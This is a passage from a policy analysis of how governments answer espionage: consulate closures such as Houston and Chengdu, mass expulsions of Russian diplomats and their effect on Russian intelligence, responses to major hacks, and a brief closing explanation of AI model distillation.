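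Former counterintelligence officials were also doubtful. One told Axios that Houston had been "the lowest priority of all the consulates" for American counterintelligence. Another said there was "certainly enough intelligence activity" there, but that it was not a hotbed. Danny Russel, who ran East Asia policy at the State Department until 2017, could think of nothing China could do from Houston that it could not do from its other posts or through officers without diplomatic cover.

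Research published ten months later gave the government's claim some support. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) examines China's science and technology diplomats, who look for foreign inventions that Chinese firms might want. The Chinese science ministry publishes their suggestions in a monthly bulletin. Of the 642 projects the bulletin listed from 2015 to 2020, 77 came from the United States, and the Houston consulate referred 89 percent of those, or about 69. It referred more projects than any other Chinese diplomatic post. It also co-sponsored matchmaking events that drew about 300 American businesses a year.

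But most of this was open deal-making. In September 2016, for example, the consulate recommended that Chinese firms work with Drylet, an American company that sells wastewater treatment products. Drylet signed a cooperation agreement with a company in Nanjing 14 months later. The consulate also recommended that Chinese firms acquire an engine transmission from Orbital Traction, which later did research for the US Navy. Such deals are not espionage, and a government that objects to them can block them with investment screening and export controls.

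This may explain why the two sets of officials disagreed so sharply. If the consulate mostly brokered legal deals, counterintelligence officers would have found few leads there, but officials worried about American technology reaching China by any route could reasonably have called it a hub. The public evidence supports that description better than it supports the charge of theft, though the government's classified evidence may be stronger.

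### Election-year politics

The US ordered the consulate closed less than four months before a presidential election. WRAL's *US move to shut China's Houston consulate draws questions about political motives* (2020), a CNN report, describes a White House strategy of toughness on China, which officials had privately said would lift President Trump's poll numbers and deflect blame for the pandemic. Jeff Moon, a former US trade official for China, called the closure "red meat for Trump supporters". Senator Angus King, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, said he knew of no recent intelligence about Chinese activities that might have driven the decision.

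Moon also thought that the administration had chosen Houston because it was a safe target. The two governments informally paired their consulates, and Houston's partner was the American consulate in Wuhan, which the United States had evacuated in January because of the coronavirus. China could have retaliated by closing an office that was already empty. An administration official told the Associated Press that the United States would not reopen the Wuhan consulate anyway and that this might soften China's response.

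Demers gave a different account of the timing, saying that the closure was unrelated to the hacking indictment and followed a "slow buildup" of activity, with no single trigger. US officials also said that the FBI had strongly supported the closure, which makes it hard to dismiss as a campaign stunt. A long-standing complaint and an electoral motive probably both played a part. The complaint would explain why the FBI wanted to act against the consulate, but not why the president agreed that July. A former official told CNN that Trump had often resisted tougher measures against China in the past because he feared for his trade negotiations.

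### What a closure takes away

Unlike an ordinary expulsion, closing a consulate eliminates staff positions as well as removing the people who hold them. The Justice Department official at the Friday briefing said the United States was also preventing the Houston staff from moving to other Chinese diplomatic posts. Without that restriction, China could have continued some of the same work from its consulates in Los Angeles or New York.

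The sending state also loses a building that the host's police cannot freely enter, where its staff can store files, talk privately and send encrypted messages home. Moving such an office in three days is difficult, which probably explains the fires in Houston. A short deadline may also help the receiving state gather intelligence. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, later said that "the amount of information that we got out of that consulate is extraordinary", according to Click2Houston's *Houston FBI warns of economic espionage after shutdown of Chinese consulate*. He did not say what the information was, or whether it came from the building.

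A consulate also gives the sending state a permanent presence in a region. The Houston consulate's district covered eight southern states, according to a report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) on the order to close the Chengdu consulate. Chengdu's district covered Sichuan, Yunnan, Guizhou, Chongqing and Tibet. A local presence matters more in China, where the authorities restrict foreigners' access to Tibet, than in the United States, where a Chinese official or businessman can learn a good deal about Texas by visiting.

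When a consulate closes, ordinary people lose its services. The immediate effect in Houston was that residents could no longer apply for Chinese visas there, according to an interview by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Six months later, China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted American business figures who called the closure extremely disruptive and wanted both consulates to reopen. The newspaper had an interest in publishing such views, though they are plausible.

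Dean Cheng wrote in the Heritage Foundation's *Closure of China’s Consulate in Houston Signals Continuing Decline in U.S.-China Relations* (2020) that expelling diplomats is the typical response to espionage, whereas shutting a diplomatic facility signals a wider downgrading of relations.

### Who lost more

Chengdu was a fairly small post, with about 15 American diplomats. Axios' *China's consulates do a lot more than spy* (2020) describes it as mainly a visa office and not a major American intelligence hub. But it had some intelligence role. It appeared on a secret map of American surveillance sites that Edward Snowden leaked, and in 2016 China reportedly seized one of its staff, a suspected American intelligence officer, off the street. The consulate also gave the Americans access they probably would not have had from Beijing. In 2012 a senior Chinese police official, Wang Lijun, fled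 there from his boss, the politician Bo Xilai, whose career soon ended in a corruption scandal.

China's choice of the Chengdu consulate was a moderate one. Closing the Wuhan consulate would have barely harmed the United States, while closing the one in Shanghai or Hong Kong would have done far more damage. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told AFP that the choice of Chengdu over a more prominent post suggested that Beijing did not want to derail relations completely.

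Cohen suggested that the State Department may have expected China to lose more from an exchange of closures, since the pandemic had left the American posts thinly staffed. That may have been right in the short run, but over a longer period the United States probably lost more that it could not replace. It gave up its only consulate in western China when it wanted information about the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China lost an office that was good at finding American partners for its companies, but it kept its embassy, four other consulates and every method of intelligence collection that does not need a consulate.

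Neither post appears to have reopened. When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents and the loan of two giant pandas. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) does not mention consulates.

### Chinese collection after Houston

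The clearest change after the closure was in the science ministry's bulletin, which had previously listed about 14 new American projects a year. As of May 2021, Fedasiuk and colleagues had found only one since the closure, from a virtual reality therapy company in Massachusetts. But the pandemic had also stopped most travel and business events. And because Houston had supplied nearly all the American entries, their number might have fallen even if Chinese firms were finding the same partners in other ways.

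There is no comparable count for secret collection. A former senior intelligence official told Axios that the closure "won't deter them domestically", because China relies less on diplomats than on travellers, researchers and community figures. Hackers in China could also continue as before. The Washington Times (2021) reported that by April 2021 the US National Institutes of Health had told Congress that 500 scientists were under investigation over links to China and other foreign powers. In 2025 the Justice Department brought charges in two more Chinese espionage cases with links to Houston, according to American Grit's *Espionage Exposed* (2025). These cases show that spying continued but not whether it declined, and prosecutions often reach court years after the events. The closure's effect on technology theft is therefore unknown, though probably not large.

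### Russia's consulates in San Francisco and Seattle

The United States had already closed two Russian consulates near important technology companies. It closed the San Francisco consulate, near Silicon Valley, in 2017 and the Seattle consulate, near Boeing's factories and a naval submarine base, in 2018.

The United States closed Russia's San Francisco consulate in 2017 and its Seattle consulate in 2018, but neither closure was a punishment for stealing technology. Axios traces the first to Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election, though the immediate trigger was Moscow's order in summer 2017 that the United States cut hundreds of staff from its missions in Russia. The second was part of the American response to the poisoning of Sergei Skripal. Technology does seem to have influenced the choice of Seattle, because the White House cited the city's proximity to Boeing and a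 submarine base. Once a government has decided to close a consulate, it may pick one that is well placed for spying.

Russia replied to the Seattle closure by shutting the American consulate in St Petersburg. It gave Romania and Germany the same answer in 2026.

### Constanta and Bonn

In May 2026 a drone that Romanian authorities said was Russian hit the roof of an apartment building in Galati, in eastern Romania. President Nicusor Dan announced that Romania would close Russia's consulate in Constanta and declared the consul general persona non grata, according to Xinhua's *Russia summons Romanian ambassador over consulate closure* (2026). Russia denied responsibility. On 25 June it withdrew its consent for Romania's consulate in St Petersburg and expelled the consulate's acting head. Romania's foreign ministry called the response "predictable", according to Pro TV's *Moscova anunță represaliile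 împotriva României, după închiderea consulatului rus din Constanța* (2026).

The German case began on 4 August, when someone tried to attack Leipzig/Halle Airport with a drone carrying explosives. The drone was found near a Ukrainian aircraft, and specialists defused it. On 1 September Germany blamed Russia and announced that it would close the Russian consulate in Bonn on 18 September, which gave the Russians 17 days to leave, compared with the three days China had in Houston. Germany also ended the agreement for the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin, and promised wider EU sanctions and stricter entry controls, according to Xinhua's *Germany blames Russia for drone incursion, closes Russian Consulate General* (2026).

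Russia again denied involvement. On 7 September it ordered the German consulate in St Petersburg to close by the same date as the Russian consulate in Bonn, and gave staff at the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural organisation, less than a week to leave, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Orders Closures of German Consulate and Cultural Centers in Tit-for-Tat Move* (2026). The Russian embassy said that more than 150 staff and relatives would have to leave Germany. Hürriyet Daily News' *Germany, Russia order consulate closures in sabotage dispute* reports that Germany was left with only its Moscow embassy in Russia. With no German consulates left to close, Russia would have to respond to a further German closure in some other way.

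### Has technology theft alone ever closed a consulate?

No consulate closure seems to be a clear case of retaliation for technology espionage. The closures in Seattle, Constanta and Bonn followed physical attacks, or what the receiving states believed were physical attacks, and the one in San Francisco followed election interference and a dispute over staff numbers. Houston comes closest, since the United States gave intellectual property as its first reason. But US officials also accused China of intimidating dissidents, lobbying local politicians and mistreating American diplomats, while the two governments were quarrelling over the pandemic, trade and Hong Kong.

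The choice of Houston also suggests that technology was not the only motive. Moon argued that if intellectual property had been the real reason, the United States would have closed China's San Francisco consulate, which covers Silicon Valley. A former American intelligence official told Axios, "San Francisco is the real gem but the U.S. won't close it."

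## The mass expulsions of Russian diplomats and their effect on spying

Most of what outsiders know about how expulsions affect an intelligence service comes from Russia's experience. Western governments expelled large groups of Russian diplomats in 2001, 2016, 2018 and 2022, and several European security services later publicly described how Russian spying had changed. Technology theft was not the main reason for any of these expulsions.

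| Year | Trigger | Officials removed | Russia's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Arrest of the FBI spy Robert Hanssen | 50 from the United States | 50 Americans |
| 2016 | Election interference and harassment of US diplomats | 35 from the United States | None for seven months, then a cut of 755 staff at US missions |
| 2018 | Poisoning of Sergei Skripal | More than 150 from over two dozen countries and NATO | About 150 diplomats, and the US consulate in St Petersburg |
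| 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | More than 600 from Europe by November | More than 100 diplomats by May |

### What set off each round

The FBI arrested Hanssen, one of its own agents, in February 2001 for spying for Moscow. On 22 March the United States declared four Russian diplomats persona non grata. State Department spokesman Boucher (2001) said in *Expulsion of Russian Intelligence Officers* that all four were intelligence officers implicated in the case. ABC News' *U.S. Expels 50 Russian Diplomats* reported that Washington also gave 46 others until 1 July to leave. These 46 expulsions seem to have had less to do with Hanssen than with what Boucher called "longstanding concerns about the level of their intelligence presence", which the arrest gave Washington an occasion to act on.

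Russia's national security adviser, Sergei Ivanov, said Moscow would take its time and expel the people "most precious to the Americans", according to RFE/RL (2001). Moscow publicly named only four, but US officials said it had ordered out 50, according to Al Bawaba's *US Says Russia to Expel 50 American Diplomats in Spy Row* (2001). The US and Russian presidents held a friendly summit in June and agreed to resume high-level security contacts, but 46 diplomats from each side still went home, the Jamestown Foundation reported.

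In 2016, Obama expelled 35 people whom he called intelligence operatives and shut two Russian compounds, in Maryland and New York. His *Statement on United States Actions in Response to Malicious Cyber Activity* (2016) cited both Russian hacking aimed at the US election and the harassment of American diplomats in Moscow. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) lists the expulsions as a response to the harassment and financial sanctions as the response to the hacking, although people usually remember the expulsions as punishment for the hacking.

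Vladimir Putin did not retaliate for the expulsion at first, hoping that relations would improve under Donald Trump. In July 2017, after Congress passed new sanctions, he ordered the United States to cut 755 staff from its missions, according to DW's *Russia to expel hundreds of US mission staff* (2017). That left 455, the number of staff Russia said it had in the United States. The cut was more than twenty times the size of the expulsion, though Russia was also responding to the sanctions.

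In March 2018 Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats, all of whom it identified as undeclared intelligence officers, over the nerve agent attack on Skripal, a former Russian officer, and his daughter. According to Chatham House, this was a much stronger response than Britain's to the murder in London of Alexander Litvinenko, another former Russian officer. In solidarity, 26 other countries expelled more than 120 suspected intelligence officers. The United States expelled 60 of them, 48 at the Russian embassy and 12 at Russia's mission to the United Nations. It announced the closure of the Russian consulate in Seattle the same day, but an official said at a briefing published by the White House (2018) that the closure was not a response to spying on any particular base or installation. Russia expelled 60 Americans in return, and its officials said that about 150 foreign diplomats would have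 to leave in all, according to The Washington Times (2018).

The 2022 round was much larger. Within two months of the invasion of Ukraine, more than 25 members of NATO and the European Union had expelled over 400 Russian diplomats, according to *Curtailing Russia*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Many acted after reports that Russian troops had killed civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv. Poland expelled 45 and Germany 40. Japan, which had expelled nobody in 2018, expelled eight. Hungary and Turkey declined to take part. Britain, which had already removed many officers in earlier rounds, did not join either.

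Russia continued to retaliate the following year, and some of its responses went further than the expulsions that prompted them. In June 2023 Finland expelled nine Russian embassy staff for intelligence work. A month later Russia expelled nine Finns and closed Finland's consulate in St Petersburg, according to Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs (2023).

### Technology collectors among the expelled

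Governments did not publish what each expelled officer had been collecting, so outsiders cannot count the technology specialists, but there were almost certainly some. In 2020, the Netherlands expelled an SVR officer who had built a network in the Dutch high-tech sector while working from the Russian embassy in The Hague. Fifteen months after that case became public, the Netherlands expelled 17 more Russian diplomats. The foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, told parliament that all 17 were intelligence officers under diplomatic cover, according to NL Times' *Netherlands expels 17 Russian diplomats accused of espionage* (2022). Dutch military intelligence later named the high-tech sector as one reason Russia spies on the country, and at least one of the 17 had probably worked on it.

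If some of the diplomats expelled in 2018 and 2022 were stealing technology, Western governments disrupted some technology espionage while punishing Russia for other acts. Dozens of countries joined the expulsions in response to a chemical weapon attack in Britain and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the size of the expulsions is weak evidence of how a government would respond to stolen technology alone.

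### How many were spies, and how far stations shrank

Estimates of how many of the expelled officials were spies vary with the country and the standard of proof. US officials said that all 60 of the Russians they expelled in 2018 were intelligence officers. France expelled 41 in 2022 but accused only six of specific acts of espionage, after a long investigation. According to MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), governments had expelled more than 600 Russian officials from Europe by November 2022, and MI5 judged that over 400 of them, about two-thirds, were spies. In October 2024 McCallum, the head of MI5, put the total at more than 750 and said that "a great majority of them" were spies, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*.

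In July 2022, Richard Moore, then head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that European countries had expelled roughly half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover in Europe, according to The Record's *MI6 chief*. He said this had probably halved Russia's ability to spy. His first estimate implies that Russia had about 800 such officers in Europe before the invasion. He may have based the second on the first by assuming that half the officers do half the spying. But an officer who runs a well-placed source matters more than one who runs none, and a count of expulsions does not show which kind a country has expelled.

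Finland has given the clearest account of how a single station was affected. The Independent quoted Antti Pelttari, the director of the Finnish security service Supo, as saying that the Russian intelligence station in Finland shrank to about half its former size during 2022, mainly because of expulsions and visa refusals. That was before Finland expelled the nine officials in 2023. The British government removed the last Russian military intelligence officer from Britain in 2024, according to Al Jazeera's *MI5 chief says Russia and Iran behind rise in assassination plots* (2024). That is a stronger result than halving a station, though Britain could expel only officers it knew about.

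In 2018, the United States expelled 60 of what officials called "well over 100" Russian intelligence officers. An official confirmed to a reporter that more than 40 would remain, but argued that the FBI could protect Americans better with fewer officers to watch.

These figures all come from governments and services that pressed for the expulsions or carried them out, so the sources had an interest in presenting the expulsions as a success. But they also had information that nobody else had, and British and Finnish officials independently described the same pattern.

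### Stopping replacements

McCallum called the replacement of expelled officers "restocking" and said that preventing it was the other half of the method Britain had used since 2018. In the four and a half years after it expelled the 23 officers, Britain refused more than 100 Russian diplomatic visa applications on national security grounds. Russia would have sent some new people anyway, because embassies rotate their staff every few years, but the refusals suggest that it kept trying to send officers whom Britain recognised.

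Visa refusals also attract less attention than expulsions. The applicant has not yet moved, no family has to be sent home in three days, and the host does not have to announce anything. The host does need to know which applicants are intelligence officers. Identifying them probably became easier after 2022, since an officer whom one European country has expelled will find it hard to take up a post in another that shares its intelligence. McCallum said in 2024 that Britain and its allies were keeping Russian capability down by denying visas to people they considered spies, according to Khaleej Times' *MI5 spy chief details security threats facing UK* (2024).

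The expulsions left Western services with fewer known officers to watch and may also have removed potential sources inside Russian intelligence. John Sipher, who once ran the CIA's Russia operations, said that Russians posted abroad are often easier to recruit than Russians at home, where recruitment is "almost impossible", according to Axios' *U.S. and Europe crack down on Russian spies*.

### How Russian services adapted

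Supo said in 2023 that Russian intelligence had traditionally operated abroad mainly under diplomatic cover, and that Russia would have to find ways to compensate. Russia had several options, and the evidence that it used them is stronger for some than for others.

Russia could send officers without official cover. In November 2024 Supo said that Russian officers might increasingly pose as journalists or researchers (Krychkovska, 2024, *Finland believes Russian spies increasingly pretend to be journalists and researchers*). This was a forecast, with no published cases to support it. Such cover suits technology collection fairly well because a researcher has ordinary reasons to contact engineers and attend conferences, but officers who use it risk prison.

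In April 2022 the Netherlands turned back an officer of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, who had travelled from Brazil on a Brazilian identity to target the International Criminal Court in The Hague, according to AIVD (2022). He is the best-documented illegal, a spy who works under a false nationality. The Netherlands had expelled the 17 diplomats only weeks earlier, and a false nationality takes years to build, so the GRU must have prepared him long before the expulsions. Preparing illegals is too slow and expensive for them to replace hundreds of embassy officers quickly. Several European countries also arrested deep-cover spies in 2022, and Bertrand and Sciutto, in *Russia’s Ukraine war effort running ‘out of steam’*, list those arrests and the expulsions among the reasons for Russia's reduced ability to spy.

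Officers can also travel from Moscow for short visits, or meet their sources in other countries. Travel became harder after 2022, and Supo listed restrictions on crossing the Finnish border among the factors that had weakened Russian operations. Meeting elsewhere avoids that problem, and the KGB met its agent Geoffrey Prime abroad after Britain's expulsions of 1971. The Northern Voices' *Espionage Evolution How Russian Spies Are Disguising as Journalists in Finland* reports that recruiting informants has become slower and more difficult, and that Supo has warned that Russian intelligence may focus on Finns who live in Russia or in third countries. A technology firm's employee may therefore be easier to approach on a business trip than at home.

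The evidence that Russia hired other people to do the work is firmer. McCallum said in October 2024 that Russian state actors had turned to proxies, including criminals, from international drug traffickers to "low-level crooks". He believed that the expulsions had forced them to use criminal networks and third-country nationals, according to Espreso's *MI5 chief says Russian intelligence is recruiting criminals to create chaos* (2024). An officer in Moscow can contact such people online and never meet them. Online contact is not new, though. The SVR officer in The Hague had approached high-tech employees through social media while he still worked at the embassy.

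Proxies are a poor substitute for embassy officers in technology espionage. A hired criminal can set fire to a warehouse but would struggle to win a chip designer's trust or know which documents to ask for. McCallum's examples of proxy work were arson and sabotage. The limits of proxies may explain why the expulsions seem to have affected Russia's services differently. The SVR, which ran the Dutch network, was "still reeling" in late 2024 even as it expanded its use of proxies, according to The Spectator Australia, while the GRU had turned to sabotage.

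Hacking is the most important alternative to human sources for stealing technology. Supo said in 2023 that Russia was trying to use cyberespionage, among other methods, to make up for its shortage of human sources. It has since reported that Russia and China both conduct extensive cyberespionage against Finland's technology sector and research institutions, according to The Record. It is difficult to say how much of Russia's hacking replaces the work of expelled officers, because Russia was already hacking on a large scale before 2022, including in the SolarWinds operation of 2020, and would presumably have continued with its embassies at full strength. Expulsions do not reduce the hacking, because hackers do not need to be in the country.

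### Damage without deterrence

The claim that expulsions hurt Russian intelligence is well supported, but their record of deterring Russia is much worse. Britain expelled Russian diplomats in 2007 over Litvinenko's murder, and 11 years later Russian agents tried to kill Skripal. More than two dozen countries responded to that attack, and a US official said the measures made clear to Russia that "its actions have consequences". Four years later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nobody expected expulsions to prevent a war, and The Soufan Center's *Spy Games* (2022) judged that the 2022 expulsions would not affect Russia's military decisions. A fairer test is whether Russia did less spying and sabotage in the countries that expelled its officers.

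Russian intelligence does not seem to have become less active since the expulsions. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in 2024 that the GRU was on "a sustained mission to generate mayhem" on British and European streets, with "increasing recklessness". MI5's investigations of threats from foreign states had risen by 48 percent in a year. The number of people it was investigating for such activity rose by 35 percent over the following year, according to *'A new era'* (Paton Walsh, 2025). In 2026 Romania and Germany closed the Russian consulates in Constanta and Bonn over drone incidents that they blamed on Russia. Denmark expelled a Russian military attaché in November 2026 over an alleged plot to murder a Ukrainian rapper.

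MI5's figures cover all hostile states, and Iran accounts for many of the cases, including 20 plots between 2022 and October 2024. They also measure what MI5 investigated, which depends on its staff and priorities. Kongkini similarly points out in *Mapping the 2022-2025 Spike in Expelled Intelligence Officers* that the expulsions could reflect better counterintelligence as easily as more spying. Russia might also have done even more if its stations had been at full strength. But if the expulsions had worked as a deterrent, there should have been some sign of restraint, and neither British nor Finnish officials reported any. Supo instead said in March 2025 that the end of the war in Ukraine would free Russian resources for use elsewhere in Europe, according to AFP's *Peace in Ukraine could trigger more Russian ‘hostile activity’ across Europe* (2025).

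The expulsions may have changed Russian behaviour for the worse. Embassy officers have careers to protect and can weigh the diplomatic consequences of an operation. A criminal paid to commit arson has less reason to care about those consequences, and his employer in Moscow may care less about losing him. If McCallum is right that expulsions pushed Russia towards proxies, then European governments faced fewer professional spies and probably more amateur saboteurs. That change might still benefit companies with secrets to protect, but it would be much worse for warehouse owners at risk of arson. But the war itself gave Russia a strong motive for sabotage, so the expulsions cannot explain all of it.

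### Embassy officers in 2026

Four years after the largest round of expulsions, European governments were still finding Russian intelligence officers in diplomatic posts. Italy, which had expelled 30 Russians in April 2022, expelled two military attachés in July 2026 after arresting two people over a leak of classified information. The Insider identified both attachés as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in an earlier report linked from its *Cyprus expels two Russian diplomats suspected of espionage* (2026). The main suspect in the leak was a former officer of the Carabinieri, Italy's military police force, and prosecutors were investigating five other people, according to The Straits Times. The foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, said Italy had caught the attachés "red-handed", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russia expels two Italian diplomats, country's foreign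 ministry says*.

Austria expelled seven Russians in 2026, three in May over the antennas on Russian diplomatic buildings and four in October, bringing its total since 2020 to 18. Three of the October group worked at the embassy and the fourth at Russia's mission to the Vienna-based Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, according to ABC News. International organisations in Vienna give Russia more diplomatic posts there than relations with Austria alone would justify. In August The Insider reported data suggesting that one in six Russian diplomats in Austria might have ties to intelligence agencies.

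The case in Cyprus is the only one of the three in which officials mentioned technology. In mid-November Cyprus ordered two Russian diplomats to leave. Local officials told Politico that its intelligence service had uncovered a network that sought classified information about the security of Cyprus and the EU. The network had also allegedly sought information on technologies that EU sanctions bar from Russia. The diplomats had been in contact with Cypriots who had access to confidential material. The government did not name them, but The Insider compared the foreign ministry's published lists of diplomats and found that the Russian mission had 36 in October and 34 in November, with two attachés no longer listed.

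These were small expulsions in response to particular operations, much closer to the Dutch case of 2020 than to the mass removals of 2022. They show that Russia still thought diplomatic cover worth using, and that at least some of its officers could still recruit or meet sources from an embassy. They do not show that the earlier expulsions failed, because even a station of five officers can cause a scandal, and a counterintelligence service with fewer people to follow may well catch a larger share of them.

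### How long the damage lasts

The Soufan Center, a security research organisation in New York, predicted in April 2022 that the disruption caused by the expulsions would end "once the Russian intelligence services adjust". CSIS argued the same spring that the effects would last, because European countries were unlikely to accept replacements soon. The Soufan Center also thought that permanent cuts in the number of Russians allowed at embassies in Europe could have a lasting effect, and it wanted governments to make them. Both predictions therefore depend on whether host countries let Russia replace the expelled staff.

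In 2001 the United States removed 50 Russians to shrink an intelligence presence that it considered too large. This did not settle the problem, and by 2018 US officials were again complaining of an "unacceptably high number" of Russian operatives. There is no public count for the years in between, so it is unclear whether the presence shrank and then recovered or never shrank very much.

Britain's approach has had a more lasting effect. Its ban on replacements after 1971 hampered the KGB for years. After 2018 Britain used visa refusals to similar effect, and by 2024 it had removed the last Russian military intelligence officer it knew of. NATO went further when it cut the permanent size of Russia's mission in 2018 and halved what was left in October 2021. Moscow responded by suspending the mission's work.

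Even a permanent limit on embassy staff applies only to people with diplomatic status. A strict limit can keep a station small for decades if the host accepts the same limit in Moscow, but it cannot stop a researcher with a false biography from entering the country or a hacker in Moscow from copying a firm's files. In April 2024, two years after the Netherlands expelled the 17 officers, the head of Dutch military intelligence said that the Russian threat was still "major", and other spies were probably still in the country, according to DutchNews' *NL remains a major target for Russian spies* (2024).

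## How governments have answered hacking and the copying of AI models

A hacker who copies a company's files from an office in Shanghai or Moscow holds no diplomatic post in the victim's country, so expelling embassy officials does not stop the hacker from working. When France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983, it removed people who met sources and collected documents, which disrupted the theft as well as punishing Moscow. An expulsion after a hack can still punish and send a signal, but the expelled officials probably had no part in the operation.

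Hackers can do most of their work over the internet without anyone's help in the receiving state, but a few operations involve people there. In April 2018 the Netherlands caught four GRU officers with hacking equipment in a hired car parked next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The officers had entered on diplomatic passports, and the Dutch put them on a plane to Moscow. That ended the operation, because they had to be near the building to break into its wireless network. Embassy officers can also help hackers in their own country, for example by recruiting an employee to plug an infected drive into a company's computer.

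### Five intrusions and one round of expulsions

The United States has blamed foreign governments for many major intrusions since 2014, but it expelled diplomats over only one of the five below.

| Case | What the hackers took | When officials named a culprit | Main US response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military hackers, 2014 | Nuclear plant designs, solar production data and other business secrets | May 2014, about four years after the theft of the plant designs | Criminal charges |
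| Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | Records on about 22 million people | June 2015, informally, about two months after the discovery | No public penalty |
| Aviation secrets, 2018 | Data on jet engines | October 2018, more than three years after the last intrusions | Criminal charges |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Government emails, security tools and some source code | January 2021, tentatively, within a month of the discovery | Ten expulsions and financial sanctions |
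| Telecom networks, 2024 | Call records, some private conversations and data on wiretaps | October 2024, about a month after the first press reports | Sanctions on one company and a reward for information |

In 2014, the Justice Department accused five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese military in Shanghai, of breaking into five American companies and a trade union. It had never charged another state's officials with hacking for commercial gain. One of the victims, Westinghouse, was building four nuclear reactors in China with a state-owned company. According to the indictment, one of the officers stole Westinghouse's specifications in 2010 for the pipes and their routes through the plant buildings. China called the charges fabricated and suspended a joint working group on cyber security, but neither government expelled anyone.

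The officers were in China, and none of them has stood trial. The indictment may still have done more than an expulsion would have. It set out evidence in detail, which governments rarely do when they expel diplomats. In September 2015, while the United States was preparing sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye later reported that Chinese intrusions had been falling since mid-2014. It attributed the decline partly to a reorganisation of the Chinese military and exposure by private researchers, so it is unclear how much the indictment contributed.

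Hackers stole personal data, not technology, from the Office of Personnel Management, which ran background checks on federal employees. They took 5.6 million people's fingerprints and the forms on which applicants describe their finances, relatives and foreign contacts. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect but said the United States would have done the same given the chance. The Obama administration never formally accused China. The New York Times reported in July 2015 that officials had considered expelling known Chinese agents but thought this would be largely symbolic, and feared that stronger options would escalate the conflict.

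The only people known to have left an embassy over the breach were Americans. The Washington Post reported that the CIA had withdrawn officers from Beijing as a precaution. China could have identified them by checking which names on the embassy's staff list were missing from the stolen State Department records.

The aviation case was much closer to the technology espionage of the Cold War. In October 2018 the Justice Department charged two officers of the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, six hackers, and two employees of a French aerospace company that was developing a jet engine with an American partner. A Chinese state-owned company was trying to build a similar engine. The hackers allegedly broke into the French company and several American parts suppliers between 2010 and 2015. One of the French company's employees infected its network with malware that an intelligence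 officer had given him. He worked at its office in Suzhou, in eastern China, so the officers could recruit and meet him without leaving the country.

American investigators did catch another officer from the Jiangsu branch, Xu Yanjun, who had been trying to obtain fan-blade technology from GE Aviation. They lured him to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. He had no diplomatic immunity, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. If he had done the same work as a diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, the United States could only have expelled him.

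SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. In 2020 Russia's SVR slipped malicious code into an Orion update that about 18,000 customers downloaded. It used this access to go further into the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the operation that December. On 15 April 2021 the Biden administration blamed the SVR by name and expelled ten officials from Russia's diplomatic mission in Washington. It also sanctioned six Russian technology companies and barred American banks from buying new Russian government bonds directly from the issuer. Russia expelled ten Americans and stopped the US embassy from employing local staff.

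The expulsions did not stop the hackers. Six weeks later Microsoft reported that the same group had sent malicious emails to about 3,000 accounts at more than 150 organisations.

The telecom intrusions came to light in autumn 2024. A group that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecom companies. It had gathered call records in bulk, obtained some conversations of people in government and politics, and reached data on court-ordered wiretaps. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a company in Sichuan that it said was directly involved, and in April the FBI offered up to $10 million for information. In December the Financial Times reported that Washington had dropped a plan to sanction the Ministry of State Security itself because it did not want to upset a trade truce with China.

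### Why SolarWinds was different

Timing may have mattered a little, since the charges of 2014 and 2018 came years after most of the thefts, when an expulsion would have looked late. But American officials expelled nobody after the personnel and telecom breaches either, though they blamed China for those within weeks or months.

The kind of secret stolen does not explain the difference. American officials have long argued that states may spy on each other's governments but should not hack companies to help their own firms. By that standard, the commercial thefts deserved a harsher response than SolarWinds, which was mainly government espionage. The White House argued that SolarWinds was worse than ordinary spying because of its scale and because private victims had to pay for the clean-up, but the personnel and telecom breaches were also enormous.

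In April 2021 the United States punished Russia for the SolarWinds hack, interference in the 2020 election and the occupation of Crimea in a single package of measures. The White House listed the ten expulsions without tying them to any one offence, so the link between hacking and expulsion is weaker than it appears. The link was also loose in 2016, when the White House presented the expulsion of 35 Russians as a response to the harassment of American diplomats.

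The most important difference was probably that the culprit was Russia. The United States had already expelled large groups of Russians in 2001, 2016 and 2018, so another round was familiar and Russia's reply was predictable. It had no such habit with China. In 2019 it secretly expelled two Chinese embassy officials who had driven onto a military base in Virginia, and The New York Times reported that they appeared to be the first Chinese diplomats it had expelled for suspected spying in more than 30 years. The United States also had more to lose from a quarrel with China, since its trade with China in 2020 was more than twenty times its trade with Russia.

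In July 2021, the Biden administration and its allies blamed hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security for breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world. This was another huge intrusion, only months after SolarWinds and under the same president. The United States condemned it jointly with its allies and announced charges against four Chinese nationals over a separate hacking campaign, but expelled no diplomats and imposed no sanctions.

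### How distillation copies a model

Since 2025, American companies and officials have accused Chinese firms of copying AI models through distillation, which does not require breaking into a network. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the strong model also shows its reasoning, the developer can train on that too. AI companies often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The accusers say the Chinese firms distilled other companies' models, violating the terms of use and using accounts that hid the firms' identities.

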